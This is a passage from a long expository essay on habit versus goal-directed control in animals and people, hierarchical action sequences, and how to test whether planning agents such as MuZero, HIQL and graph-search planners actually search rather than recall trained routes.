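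Failing the devaluation test is harder to interpret than passing it. When a rat presses a lever as often for devalued food as for food it still wants, many researchers conclude that the action is a habit. Balleine and Dezfouli object that this conclusion rests on finding no difference, which a weak experiment would also produce. The animal might be confused, might have forgotten which action brings which food, or might fail to connect what it knows with what it wants. A goal-directed process would then be in control but working badly. Conditioned reflexes also persist when they no longer affect the outcome, and they are not habits in this sense.

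In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning* (2017), rats failed the devaluation test after 2 or 8 training sessions, passed it after 16, and failed again after 31. Two sessions are hardly enough to form a habit. When the rats could choose between their usual lever and an unfamiliar one, those with 31 sessions clearly told them apart and pressed the usual one in rapid bursts. The early and late failures therefore seem to have different causes.

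### Competition or a choice among habits

On the traditional view, habits and goal-directed control compete. A rat first presses the lever because it expects food. With practice, the link between seeing the lever and pressing it strengthens until this link, rather than the expectation of food, drives the pressing. One piece of evidence is that disabling the dorsolateral striatum, a region deep in the brain, can make even heavily practised actions sensitive to devaluation again. But Balleine and Dezfouli point out that habits are also fast, so a habitual action may be over before the slower evaluation of its outcome has begun. Disabling the habit might restore sensitivity to devaluation simply by giving the rat time to evaluate the outcome.

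The neuroscientist Nathaniel Daw and colleagues gave the competing view a precise form. In their account, a person choosing an action *a* in situation *s* draws on two estimates of its value. One comes from planning with a model, and the other is a stored value based on past rewards, like the values in a trained chooser. A standard version combines them with a weight *w* between 0 and 1:

$$Q(s,a) = w\,Q_{\text{planned}}(s,a) + (1-w)\,Q_{\text{stored}}(s,a)$$

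This is a *flat* account, because both processes evaluate the same single actions and the person weighs them up again at every step.

Dezfouli and Balleine (2013), in *Actions, Action Sequences and Habits*, propose a hierarchy instead. In their example, someone is choosing between a restaurant on their side of the road and one on the other side. A goal-directed process compares the restaurants and selects the one across the road. It then starts a habit of crossing the road, which consists of walking to the crossing point, looking left and crossing. These actions run in order without a fresh evaluation of each one. When the sequence ends, the goal-directed process resumes and chooses from the menu.

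On the flat account, the person would decide again at the crossing point whether habit or planning should determine the next action. On the hierarchical account, the person has already chosen the restaurant, and habit carries out part of that choice rather than competing to make it.

### Two key presses and a slot machine

Dezfouli and Balleine tested the two accounts by adapting a task used by Daw and colleagues. Fifteen people each played 270 rounds of a computer game. In each round, they pressed a left or right key, and one of two slot machines appeared. They then pressed left or right again, and either won money or did not.

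Suppose the left key usually led to machine A and the right key to machine B. Each key led to its usual machine in 70% of rounds and to the other in 30%, and these figures never changed. Each key on each machine paid out with a probability of either 0.7 or 0.2. After every round, the game had a one in seven chance of resetting the payout probabilities at random, so people had to keep looking for the best option.

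If the best key on machine A pays out with probability 0.2 and the best key on machine B with probability 0.7, a planner can compare the two opening presses:

$$\text{left: } 0.7 \times 0.2 + 0.3 \times 0.7 = 0.35 \qquad \text{right: } 0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.55$$

Suppose someone presses left, gets machine B by chance, then presses right there and wins. A planner that learns from this win that machine B is good should start the next round with the right key, because that key usually leads to B. Someone who repeats whatever worked last time should press left again. People's first presses showed a mixture of the two patterns.

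Both accounts can explain the mixture. On the flat account, people combine planning with stored values for single presses. On the hierarchical account, they sometimes choose the whole sequence "left, then right" because it was just rewarded, whichever machine appeared in between. The first press then looks habitual even though a goal-directed process chose the sequence.

The second press distinguishes the two accounts when the machine differs from the previous round's. Suppose a person presses left, machine A appears, and the person presses right and wins. In the next round the person presses left again, but machine B appears. If people choose each press separately, the win on machine A is no reason to press right on machine B. If the person has already chosen the sequence "left, then right", the second press will be right again.

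People tended to do this. In rounds with a different machine, it took both a previous win and a repeated first press to make them repeat the second press. The interaction, which measures how much the combination adds to the two separate effects, had a coefficient of 1.02 with a standard error of 0.38, about 2.7 standard errors above zero. If people had decided that the right key was good on every machine, they would have repeated it after a win whichever key they pressed first.

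Reaction times followed the same pattern. After a win and a repeated first press, people responded faster when they completed the old sequence than when they switched keys. This difference did not appear after a loss, so the effort of switching alone does not explain the slower responses.

Dezfouli and Balleine also fitted eight hierarchical models and eight flat ones to all the choices. The probability that the hierarchical family better described people in general was 0.99. The best hierarchical model fitted 12 of the 15 people better than the best flat model did, but its overall advantage was small. It scored 0.30 and the best flat model scored 0.28, on a scale where 0 means no better than guessing.

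The experiment does not show how people choose a sequence. Dezfouli and Balleine assume, partly because of earlier work with rats, that people use a model, but acknowledge that people might instead store a value for each sequence. They also say that the data cannot rule out a flat process working alongside the hierarchical one.

### Evidence for both accounts

Evidence from outside this task supports the idea that people store values for single actions. Morris and Cushman (2019), in *Model-Free RL or Action Sequences?*, note that the idea fits the activity of dopamine neurons. It also explains why people plan less when they have something else to think about or when little money is at stake, since looking up a stored value takes less effort than planning.

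Morris and Cushman changed the slot-machine game so that the two accounts predicted different opening presses. In the original game, every win ends on the same money screen, so someone running through a sequence automatically can learn, without noticing which machine appeared, that "left, then right" leads to money. In the new version, each key on each machine was worth between −5 and 5 points, and the final screen showed which combination of key and machine had produced them. A planner choosing among sequences should now notice that a high score came from machine B and pick the sequence that usually leads there.

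In data from 96 people, the effect of a high score on whether they repeated the opening press depended partly on whether that press had led to its usual machine, as planning predicts. But overall, people were also more likely to repeat the opening press after a higher score. In the researchers' simulations, planning over sequences could not produce this overall tendency, but a mixture of planning and stored values for single presses could. The same people also showed the pattern that Dezfouli and Balleine had found in the second press.

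A second experiment, with 197 people, tested how they chose sequences. Both opening keys now had the same 20% chance of leading to a third machine, so a planner had no reason to let the score on that machine affect the next opening press. The score did affect people's opening presses, which again suggests stored values. But only scores on the other two machines made people repeat the whole sequence. People therefore seem to have chosen sequences by planning, as Dezfouli and Balleine predicted, while stored values influenced their choice of single presses.

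Some of the evidence for this combination is weaker than the rest. When Morris and Cushman fitted models to the first experiment, a model with no sequences did almost as well as the best one. They also concede that a planner who misunderstood the game could appear to use stored values, for example by thinking that the left key's less common outcome was a different machine from the right key's common outcome.

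Frölich, Esmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Interaction between habits as action sequences and goal-directed behavior under time pressure*, suggest that the slot-machine game may be a poor way to create habits because its best choices keep changing. They designed a task with much more repetition, in which 100 people pressed whichever of four keys matched a target on the screen. In half the blocks, the targets followed a hidden sequence of 12 positions. Occasionally two targets appeared, and people had 600 milliseconds to choose the one more likely to earn a point. Practising the sequence biased their choices toward its next key, more strongly in people who had learned it better.

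In *Context-dependent interaction between goal-directed and habitual control under time pressure*, Wagner, Frölich and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people on a revised version of the task. Participants went through the sequence about 280 times over two days. When two targets appeared, they chose the better one 85% of the time on average. They chose it more often when it was next in the sequence and less often when the sequence led to the other target. The practised sequence therefore biased their choices but usually didn't determine them.

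For half of the participants, there was substantial evidence that the sequence influenced them less when it conflicted with the reward than when the two agreed. Across the whole group, however, a model that included this difference did not fit clearly better than one without it. Participants in this task had to watch the screen for every target, which may have made it easier to break out of the sequence than in the slot-machine game.

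### Testing different parts of a sequence

If people and animals choose whole sequences of actions, changing the outcome's value should affect whether an animal starts a sequence but have little effect on how it finishes. The result of a devaluation test can therefore depend on which part of the sequence is measured. Garr and Delamater (2019), in *Exploring the relationship between actions, habits, and automaticity*, tested this prediction with rats that earned a pellet by pressing a left lever and then a right one. One group trained for 20 days and the other for 60. Before each test, the rats ate as much as they wanted of either the type of pellet they had earned in training or a different type.

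Rats trained for 20 days and rats trained for 60 days both performed fewer left-right lever sequences when they were full of the pellets that the sequence normally earned, so even 60 days of practice had not made the whole sequence insensitive to its outcome. The 20-day rats were slower to start the sequence but not reliably slower to finish it, as Dezfouli and Balleine's theory predicts. The 60-day rats paused before the second lever instead of the first.

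The longer-trained rats are a problem for the theory, since their sequences should have been the most automatic. But the reversal depends partly on finding no reliable slowing in one half of each group's sequence, and the analysis did not directly test whether the groups slowed by different amounts.

*Opposing roles of the dorsolateral and dorsomedial striatum* (2022) reports an even less consistent result. Rats learned to poke their noses into five holes in order. In the group whose training always followed the same pattern, devaluation reduced pokes at the first and third holes but not reliably at the second, fourth or fifth. Without food, the rats soon stopped responding and completed very few full sequences, so the test could easily have missed smaller effects.

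Across these experiments, the same sequence can be sensitive to its outcome at one point and apparently insensitive at another, but those points differ between experiments. The same could happen with the delivery robot if someone told it that it no longer needed to charge. At a junction, where it chooses its next skill, it would pick another destination and pass the test. If it were halfway down the corridor and had to finish each skill before choosing again, it would drive on toward the charger and fail, and a tester who saw only the corridor might conclude that it had no goal.

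The tester therefore needs to know where one sequence ends and the next begins. Signals in the environment can affect these boundaries. *Sequence termination cues drive habits via dopamine-mediated credit assignment* (2025) compares two tasks that each required five lever presses. In one, the lever's appearance marked the start of the sequence. In the other, its withdrawal marked the end and signalled a reward. Only the end signal made animals less sensitive to devaluation and more likely to perform the presses as a unit.

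Smooth, fast performance is a less reliable sign of habit, because a skill can become fluent and still be directed at a goal. *Two facets of automaticity* reports that people whose movements became more automatic were less likely to keep responding for a devalued outcome, and a second study found the same.

### How these sequences differ from options

Dezfouli and Balleine's computer model treats each pair of key presses as an option, but people's sequences were more like macro-actions than like most options, which respond to what happens while they run. An option for the slot-machine game could start with the left key and then choose the better key for whichever machine appeared. Dezfouli and Balleine point out that if people's habits worked like this, their second presses would look much as the flat account predicts. Instead, people tended to repeat the second press even when a different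 machine appeared.

In Dezfouli and Balleine's account, the appearance of a slot machine still signals the next press, but does not determine which key the person presses. It does this only if the person has already started the sequence, whereas a simple stimulus-response link would trigger a press whenever the machine appeared. The goal-directed process can also stop a sequence partway if it detects in time that the next press is wrong. This resembles interrupting an option and would explain why people were slower when they broke off a winning sequence.

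The difference matters when a tester treats flexibility as a sign of a goal. If a person repeats a key press on the wrong machine, the mistake shows that the press was part of a sequence. A robot's corridor option makes no such mistake when it steers around a chair, but it would steer around the chair even if the robot no longer needed its charger. The tester therefore has to change the goal as well as the surroundings.

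## Whether reliance on trained skills rules out search

A person can compare several restaurants, pick one across the road and then cross by habit. An agent that plans over trained skills can divide the work in the same way, which suggests a short argument:

1. Search is a way of choosing among alternatives by comparing their predicted results with a goal.
2. Nothing in that process requires the alternatives to be untrained.
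3. Some planners over skills choose among trained alternatives in this way.
4. So an agent can rely on trained skills and still search toward a goal.

This conclusion doesn't imply that every agent with trained skills searches, and it doesn't establish whether a given detour came from search.

### Testing the premises

The first premise defines "search", so people can reject it by using the word differently. But the main rival definitions lead to the same conclusion. Hubinger and colleagues list policies and plans among the things an optimizer may search through, and a plan made of skills is still a plan. A critic would have to reserve "search" for processes that build every plan from the smallest possible movements, which would exclude not only planners over skills but also a route finder that joins stored road segments.

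An example from Wentworth supports the second premise. A program that plans a drive from Los Angeles to Seattle finds routes from Los Angeles to places on the way, such as Sacramento, and builds on those instead of generating complete routes and comparing them. The same stretches are useful for many destinations, so Wentworth expects a general-purpose search to store them. A trained skill can be reused in a similar way. It may not work every time, but the planner can allow for that in its predictions.

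Training can also leave an agent with only one course of action that it would ever consider. Such an agent doesn't search, because it has no alternatives. An untrained agent with a single course of action wouldn't meet the definition of search either.

The third premise is a factual claim that readers can check in a planner's code. The planner in *Compositional Planning with Jumpy World Models*, for example, predicts all the states a policy is likely to visit, so it can rank plans by any reward that depends on the state, not only by whether they reach a chosen place.

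### All search starts from something given

Reliance on trained skills does not by itself rule out search, because every search uses basic steps that it did not produce. A chess program gets its legal moves from the rules, and a robot that plans single steps is limited to what its motors can do. But this argument can seem too weak to be interesting. If planning over skills is search only in the sense that any choice from a list of options can be, the planner may have almost nothing to work out.

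How much the planner has to work out depends on how much each skill covers. If the delivery robot's library contains two skills, each of which drives all the way from the mail room to the charger by a different route, the planner compares two predictions and picks one. If each skill instead covers only the stretch between two junctions, and a journey passes six junctions with three ways on from each, the planner has up to 3⁶, or 729, sequences to consider. Both robots can meet the working definition, but the one with two long skills learned nearly all of its detour in training. The compatibility argument applies equally to both robots despite this difference.

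### When the skills do most of the work

A trained skill may move the robot toward the goal without a planner, whereas a legal chess move has no tendency to win the game. If the robot's policy can reach the charger from anywhere in the building, a planner that sends it to the charger makes a trivial choice. Farebrother and colleagues found something close to this in the medium maze, where the hierarchical cloning policy succeeded in 94% of runs with or without the planner.

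By contrast, the plain cloning policy never solved the four-cube task alone, so it can't have been doing all the goal-seeking there. But some of the planner's success can come from correcting single movements rather than ordering the skills well. The table separates these two effects for plain cloning.

| Task | Policy alone | Planner compares subgoals only | Planner also compares first movements |
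|---|---|---|---|
| Large maze | 18% | 24% | 73% |
| Four cubes | 0% | 72% | 76% |

In the cube task, nearly all of the gain came from choosing better subgoals. In the maze, most of it came from choosing better single movements, which skills are supposed to handle. The planner searched in both tasks, since it compared predicted results, but the search over skills contributed little in the maze.

A library may also be so well chosen that almost any sequence succeeds. Suppose a share *p* of all possible sequences reaches the charger. The planner draws *m* sequences at random and, if any of them would succeed, recognizes it. Its chance of success is

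$$1-(1-p)^m$$

If 90% of the sequences in a skill library work, a robot that picks one at random succeeds 90% of the time, and comparing two raises this to 99%. If only 1% work, comparing 256 raises the success rate from 1% to 92%. The planner follows the same procedure with both libraries, so it still searches when the library is very good, but the search adds little.

Researchers can measure how much a search adds by comparing it with random choice. Quan and colleagues' arbiter did much better than switching among the same policies at random.

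### When training also supplied the model and the values

In many planners, training produces the skills, the model that predicts results, the values that score those results and the policy that proposes candidates. A critic may reasonably ask what is left for the agent to work out when it acts.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) investigated this with MuZero, a program that learns to play games and control simulated bodies. MuZero plans over single actions, not skills, but its planning relies heavily on training. It learns a model, a policy that suggests actions and a function that estimates how good a position is. Before each action, it builds a tree of possible futures, adding one predicted position at a time along the most promising branches. It also trains its policy to imitate the results of these searches.

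The researchers switched the search on and off for different purposes in eight tasks. In the table, 0% is the performance of an untrained policy and 100% is that of the full program.

| Use of deep search | Median performance |
|---|---|
| None, only one step of lookahead in training | 46.7% |
| To choose actions during training | 66.7% |
| To compute what the policy should learn | 68.5% |
| For both of these purposes | 90.3% |
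| For both, and to choose actions when tested | 100% |

Most of the benefit came from searching during training. Agents trained with search kept about 90% of their strength when they stopped using it. The exceptions were Go on a small board and Acrobot, which involves swinging up a jointed pendulum. In both, searching when choosing actions made a large difference.

Search also worked badly without trained guidance. Hamrick and colleagues tried a search that ignored the policy's suggestions and examined actions level by level. Performance collapsed, even when a perfect simulator replaced the learned model. In Sokoban, choosing the available move with the highest estimated value was much worse than following the policy. Hamrick and colleagues suggest the value function was unreliable for moves the policy rarely made.

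A search can succeed mostly because of training, but it still takes place. In the charger example, training supplied a prediction for each stretch of the building. The planner needed these predictions to compare the atrium with the locked passage, but none of them contained the result. It made the comparison only after someone had locked the passage.

Hamrick and colleagues also ran most of their tests on the tasks used in training, where another search is least likely to improve a policy that has already learned from many. On unfamiliar mazes in a simple version of Pac-Man, search with the learned model helped very slightly. Search with an accurate simulator helped more, but the agents still did much worse than they would have after training on those mazes. These results give reason to expect only limited help from search in a new situation if the values and the policy don't carry over to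 it.

### What hand-written planners show about trained networks

Engineers wrote the planners that make the third premise true. The argument therefore shows only that a system can search while relying on trained skills. Determining how often trained networks search requires evidence from the networks themselves.

*Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that ordinary gradient-based training can produce a transformer that searches a graph, if the training data consists of suitably chosen worked examples. The network carries out depth-first search, which follows one branch as far as it can before backing up. With *k* layers it has a look-ahead horizon of

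$$1 + 2^{k-3}$$

That comes to 9 with six layers and 129 with ten. The proof shows that training can produce search, but not that it would with less carefully chosen data.

The Sokoban network learned to plan from reward alone. Bush and colleagues call a network a planner only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts on them. They also report evidence of planning in a Sokoban network with a different design and in a network that plays a small version of Pac-Man. They say it is not yet known whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

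*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* adds evidence that the Sokoban network learned a general procedure rather than a set of stored routes. The network had trained only on 10 × 10 boards, but it solved a 40 × 40 level after the researchers made the connections that extend its paths 1.4 times as strong.

The evidence from language models is mixed. A model writing a rhyming couplet may select the final word before it begins the second line. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports evidence of such planning in 23 openly available models. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested models from three families. They could read information about the coming rhyme from the models' internal activity at the line break, more clearly in larger models. But altering that activity had a real effect on the rhyme in only one model, Gemma-3-27B. The others kept relying on the last word of the first line.

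Being able to decode a later word from a model's internal state is therefore weak evidence of planning unless the model uses that information. Even Gemma's result does not meet the working definition, because a model can choose a rhyme early without comparing it with others.

### Whether search comes in degrees

Several of these objections accept that a planner searches but complain that it doesn't search very much. To make that complaint precise, someone has to say what "much" means. One could count the alternatives that the agent compares, measure how much worse it does without the planner, or ask how wide a range of goals it can serve. These measures disagree about three of the agents described so far:

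| Agent | Compared at each decision | Loss without the planner | Goals it can serve |
|---|---|---|---|
| TD3 policies in the medium maze | 256 sequences | None (65% either way) | Any place in the maze |
| Hierarchical cloning in the giant maze | 32 sequences | 37 points (79% to 42%) | Any place in the maze |
| MuZero playing Go | 150 predicted positions | Large | Winning at Go |

The agent with TD3 policies searches eight times as much as the one with hierarchical cloning if search is measured by the number of alternatives considered. But removing the planner doesn't reduce the TD3 agent's performance, so by that measure it doesn't search at all. MuZero needs its search to play Go well, but it has only one goal.

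Counting alternatives gives the hundredth candidate the same weight as the second, though later candidates can add less. In *Distilling Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for In-Context Model-Based Planning* (2025), agents performed better as they compared more candidates, but the gains levelled off at about 10. MuZero did slightly worse when Hamrick and colleagues let it add 625 positions to its tree instead of its usual number, possibly because errors in its model accumulated. A skilled planner may also need few alternatives because its first candidates are good.

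The TD3 result illustrates a different weakness of measuring the loss without the planner. The average of 65% covers five pairs of starting places and goals. With the planner, success rose from 45% to 77% on one pair and fell from 90% to 53% on another. The gains and losses happened to cancel out, so the planner changed the robot's behaviour a good deal without improving its average success.

The drop in performance from removing a planner also depends on how well the agent performs without it. If engineers train a policy to imitate the planner until the two perform equally well, removing the planner does not reduce performance, even though the planner itself hasn't changed. MuZero's training moves its policy toward this point by teaching it to imitate the search.

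The range of goals a system can pursue is a good measure of its flexibility, but it doesn't show whether the system plans, because a table with a route for every destination covers as many goals as a planner does. The range also depends on the system's trained parts. If a programmer changed MuZero's goal to losing at Go, its tree search could in principle look for losing moves, but its trained policy would still favor winning ones.

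How many alternatives an agent compares, how much it gains by comparing them and how many goals it can serve are separate measures that cannot substitute for one another, and there is no obvious way to combine them into one score. None of them establishes whether the agent compares predicted results at all, which depends on the kind of process it runs.

### Whether anyone can measure goal-directedness

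In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Nina Rajcic and Anders Søgaard raise a doubt that applies to the word "goal" in the first premise. They examine a definition under which an agent is directed toward a goal to the extent that people can predict its decisions by assuming it pursues that goal as well as possible.

Their example is a mouse in a maze that may or may not want cheese. If the maze contains no cheese, every strategy is equally good at getting it, so random wandering fits the goal of getting cheese perfectly. If there is cheese, the path that leads to it fits many goals, such as eating this piece, eating any cheese or storing food for later. If there are two mice and each responds to what the other might do, the calculation soon becomes too large to carry out.

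Rajcic and Søgaard don't think that looking inside the agent solves the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal through different internal processes. To illustrate this, they trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. In their view, a measurement of goal-directedness shows only how well a modelling framework fits a system, though they accept that such measurements can be useful in practice.

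The experiment doesn't undermine the Sokoban findings. The classifiers had to recognize a task from the raw weights of many separate networks, whereas Bush and colleagues read the activity of one network while it played and then altered that activity to check that its route changed.

*The Veto Variable* (2026) replies to the general doubt by arguing that formal measures make the interpretation explicit, because they always refer to a candidate objective. Once someone has specified "reach the charger", they can calculate how well that objective predicts the robot's choices. This is reasonable, but it leaves open which candidates to test. Hubinger and colleagues imagine an agent that learns to reach doors in mazes where every door is red. It may have learned to seek doors or to seek red things, and both fit its training equally well. A maze with blue doors would distinguish these two objectives,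 but there will always be other candidates that nobody has thought of.

Combining several kinds of evidence can narrow the list of possible goals. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) changes the agent's surroundings in controlled ways and also examines its internal representations. Rajcic and Søgaard could answer that the result still depends on which goals the researchers chose to consider.

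The compatibility argument does not need an objective measure of goals, because it also holds if "goal" means only a scoring rule. Anyone can check in the code that the planner applies the rule to predicted results, and an engineer can change the rule and see the planner's choice change. The argument does not depend on whether the robot's real goal is to reach the charger, to dock or to keep its battery full.

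Hubinger and colleagues make a related distinction between a system's "behavioral objective" and the objective an optimizer uses in its own search, which depends on how the optimizer works inside. They write that even a brick arguably has a behavioral objective, because someone can always describe it as optimizing for behaving exactly as it does.

If search is described only as a mechanism, it no longer supports the claim that the robot pursues its charger in the way that Romeo pursues Juliet. The description is also harder to apply to a trained network, where nobody has labelled a scoring rule. Researchers have to decide which activity in the network represents a path and which represents a target. They can test this interpretation by altering the supposed path and checking whether the route changes, but any other interpretation that predicts the same changes would also pass.

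## Telling a composed detour from a remembered one

An engineer can check the planner's log to see which routes it compared before the delivery robot turned toward the atrium, but an observer without the log has to judge whether search or recall was more likely to produce the detour. The detour is evidence of search only to the extent that it is more likely under search than under recall.

### How much a detour is worth as evidence

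Bayes' rule says how far an observation should shift someone's odds between two explanations:

$$\frac{P(\text{search} \mid \text{detour})}{P(\text{recall} \mid \text{detour})} = \frac{P(\text{detour} \mid \text{search})}{P(\text{detour} \mid \text{recall})} \times \frac{P(\text{search})}{P(\text{recall})}$$

The first fraction on the right is the *likelihood ratio*. Suppose a robot that searches would complete the atrium detour 80% of the time. The trainers often closed the corridor, so a robot that only recalls routes would complete the detour 76% of the time. The ratio is 0.80/0.76, or about 1.05. An observer who began with even odds and then saw the robot complete the detour should put the probability of search at about 51%.

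If the trainers never let the robot practise the atrium route as a whole, a robot that recalls routes would find it by chance only 5% of the time. The ratio is then 0.80/0.05, or 16, and the same observer's confidence that the robot composed the route should rise from 50% to 94%. A failure on the withheld route would also favour recall by nearly 5 to 1, whereas a failure on the practised route hardly favours either explanation.

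Repeating the test on a practised route doesn't help much. Even if each run counted as independent evidence, ten successful detours would give a combined ratio of only about 1.7.

Withholding the route from training largely rules out recall, but a trained chooser may also combine skills in an order it never practised. If such a chooser would complete the withheld detour 60% of the time, a success favours search over the chooser by a likelihood ratio of only 1.3. After seeing that success, an observer who began by thinking search, recall and a trained chooser equally likely should put search at 55%, the chooser at 41% and recall at 3%.

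### Tests that separate the explanations

The table lists six tests and what each kind of agent should do in each. The predictions follow from how the agents work and assume that the trained chooser does no hidden search unless the entry mentions it.

| Test | Remembered route | Trained chooser | Explicit planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train every piece but withhold the whole sequence | Fails, apart from luck | May succeed if its network generalizes | Succeeds if its predictions hold where the pieces meet |
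| Change the goal and freeze the skills | Goes to the old goal, or recalls another stored route | Picks suitable skills if the goal resembles those in training | Recomputes and picks suitable skills |
| Block a passage and update only the model | Drives to the blockage | Drives to the blockage | Turns off before reaching it |
| Corrupt the model of one skill | No change | No change | Makes the mistake that the false prediction implies |
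| Vary the planning budget | No change | No change, unless the network uses extra time to compute | Chooses worse with few candidates and better with more, up to a point |
| Look inside for rejected alternatives | At most one route | None, or competing routes as in the Sokoban network | A scored list that includes the losing routes |

Updating only the model is especially informative because it distinguishes the planner from both alternatives. The engineer has to do it while the robot can't see the passage, since a trained chooser may also react to seeing the furniture.

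Corrupting the model can make a planner take an unnecessary detour. In the earlier calculation with two routes to the charger, the north route took 10 steps and the atrium route 16. Suppose an engineer changes the model so that it predicts 15 steps instead of 5 for the stretch to the north door. The planner now values the north route at 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, and the atrium route at about 0.19, so the robot crosses the atrium even though the corridor is open. A stored route or a trained chooser would not produce this error, because neither depends on the model.

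Both tests need a model that the engineer can edit separately from the rest of the agent. In a trained network, researchers first have to find the part that predicts.

Changing the goal resembles the devaluation tests used with rats and has the same limit. If changing the planning budget makes no difference, that is weak evidence against search, because the first few candidates may already be good.

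### Checking what the training data contained

The 5% in the example depends on the route being absent from training, and researchers have sometimes assumed this wrongly. In reinforcement learning, *stitching* means joining pieces of separate recordings to solve a task that no single recording solves. For several years, researchers tested it on D4RL, a public set of mazes. Ghugare, Geist and colleagues (2024) found in *Closing the Gap between TD Learning and Supervised Learning* that most of the start and goal pairs used for testing already occurred together in the training data, so a policy could score well by imitation alone.

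Ghugare and colleagues made new recordings in the same mazes. Each recorded agent kept to its own region, and the regions overlapped only slightly. The test journeys began in one region and ended in another, so both places appeared in the recordings, but no single recording connected them. Two imitation methods did poorly on these journeys, including one that had done well on the original mazes. The researchers also tried ten times as much data and a network with more layers for one of the two methods, but neither helped much.

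They then built tiny worlds with five or seven places to find out why imitation sometimes succeeded. In one of them, every recorded agent that left the starting place went up, whatever its goal. Three of ten trained networks passed the withheld test, and all three had learned to go up from the starting place and ignore the goal. The other seven had learned to go right whenever they had the test's goal, wherever they were. When the researchers changed the recordings so that the right move depended on the goal, all ten networks failed. In another world, the number of successful networks fell from ten to zero.

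These networks passed a test on withheld routes without searching or having memorized the route. A tester can detect this by also changing the goal, since a network that doesn't use the goal will still make the same move.

An audit of the recordings can also miss start-goal pairs that training adds. Ghugare and colleagues improved one imitation method on five of six maze tasks by replacing some of the recorded goals. If a recording ended near a place that another recording passed, they used a later place from that other recording as the new goal. The network then trained on start-goal pairs that no recorded agent had connected, so those pairs were no longer withheld, even though nobody had added a recording.

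To tell whether a robot composed a detour or remembered it, an auditor has to check whether any training run took the same route, not just whether one had the same start and goal. A robot that drives from the mail room to its charger every day has made that trip thousands of times by the north corridor, but it may never have gone through the side door and the atrium.

### Mazes that supply only short pieces

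OGBench, the collection of tasks that Farebrother and colleagues used for their planner, also includes recordings designed to test stitching. Park and colleagues provide three kinds of recordings for the mazes. In the *navigate* recordings, a noisy expert walks to one random goal after another. Each *stitch* recording covers at most four cells of the maze. In the *explore* recordings, an agent keeps changing direction at random.

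The stitch recordings come close to the ideal of training an agent on every piece of a route while withholding the whole route. According to *Generative Trajectory Stitching through Diffusion Composition* (2025), each recording can start and end anywhere in the maze but covers only a short journey, while a test journey in the giant maze can cover 30 cells. An agent may have to join as many as eight pieces to complete it.

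The table shows how often three kinds of trained policy reached their goals without a planner in Park and colleagues' ant maze tests. The first figure is for policies trained on navigate recordings, and the second is for policies trained on stitch recordings.

| Maze | Cloning | Contrastive learning | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 29% → 45% | 95% → 53% | 96% → 94% |
| Large | 24% → 3% | 83% → 11% | 91% → 67% |
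| Giant | 0% → 0% | 16% → 0% | 65% → 2% |

HIQL, which uses a trained upper level to pick subgoals, lost little of its performance in the medium maze but almost all of it in the giant one. Success in the medium maze after learning from only short pieces is therefore poor evidence of a planner, because HIQL succeeds there 94% of the time with a trained chooser. Single-level policies have also improved. In the same maze, *MSPR* (2026) reports 78% for a new method that learns better representations of states and goals, compared with 56% for an earlier one.

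Cloning did better in the medium maze with the short recordings, so the two sets of recordings differ in more than length. The drop in the larger mazes is too big and too general for those other differences to explain all of it.

Opryshko, Quan and colleagues (2025), in *Test-Time Graph Search for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, added a planner to policies like these without retraining them. Their method has four steps:

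1. It picks a random sample of states from the recordings.
2. It converts the policy's own value estimates into a predicted number of steps between each pair. In the charger example, a value of 0.35 would mean 10 steps.
3. It finds the shortest path from the start to the goal through the sampled states.
4. It gives the policy the farthest state on that path that is still within easy reach, and moves this subgoal forward as the agent advances.

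The value function is unreliable over long distances and sometimes predicts a short hop where a wall is in the way. The planner therefore penalizes long hops steeply. Once the predicted distance *d* reaches a threshold τ, the hop costs

$$d \times 1000^{\,d/\tau}$$

so a hop of twice the threshold costs a million times its length. The planner will use one only if there is no chain of shorter hops.

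This method meets the working definition of search because it compares routes by predicted length and finds a new path through the same graph when the goal changes. The table shows how much it added to HIQL's performance in the giant maze for three simulated bodies: a sliding point, a four-legged ant and a humanoid.

| Body | Recordings | HIQL alone | HIQL with graph search | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
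| Ant | Navigate | 65.0% | 65.8% | 1.01 |
| Ant | Stitch | 1.4% | 78.6% | 56 |
| Humanoid | Navigate | 16.0% | 85.3% | 5.3 |
| Humanoid | Stitch | 4.4% | 78.1% | 18 |
| Point | Navigate | 43.0% | 70.9% | 1.6 |
| Point | Stitch | 0.0% | 80.9% | Very large |

The last column uses the success rates as likelihoods to show how strongly the ant reaching its goal suggests that the graph search was on. After training on navigate recordings, success is no evidence either way. After training on short pieces, it favours the graph search by 56 to 1. The body, maze and method are the same in both cases, so nearly all the difference comes from what the policy had learned to do without the search.

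Longer recordings do not always push the ratio toward 1. The humanoid gained 69 points from the search even after training on navigate recordings, presumably because its policy was still unreliable over long distances. An observer using the ratio therefore has to measure how well the policy does alone rather than infer it from the type of recording.

According to Opryshko and colleagues, graph search helps most when the task is long, the policy is reliable over short distances, and the recordings cover the places in between. It did not bring these gains in their robot arm tasks, where the goals lay outside the recorded data. An agent that searches can therefore still fail a test of withheld routes because it lacks a piece that the route needs.

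### Combining pieces without comparing routes

A network that learned only values can also join pieces of its training experience. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?* with an agent that carries boxes around a small grid. The agent has no planner. A trained network estimates the value of each of six actions, and the agent favours actions with higher values.

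In the first of two tests, the agent was trained to move boxes from one quarter of the board to an adjacent quarter. It was then tested on moving them to the diagonally opposite quarter, which takes two such moves in a row. *Temporal difference learning* uses the same kind of update as Dyna-Q, so a good result in one recording can raise values in another that passes the same place. An agent trained this way succeeded almost every time with one box but never with four.

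The agent's failures show that a withheld sequence can test more than the ability to combine learned pieces. The agent should have moved all the boxes to an adjacent quarter before moving any of them further. Sometimes it moved one box ahead too early, which left the boxes spread over the board in a way it had never seen in training. Bortkiewicz and colleagues call such a test *open*, because the natural solutions pass through unfamiliar states. The agent may therefore have failed because it could not cope with the unfamiliar state, even if it could combine the pieces.

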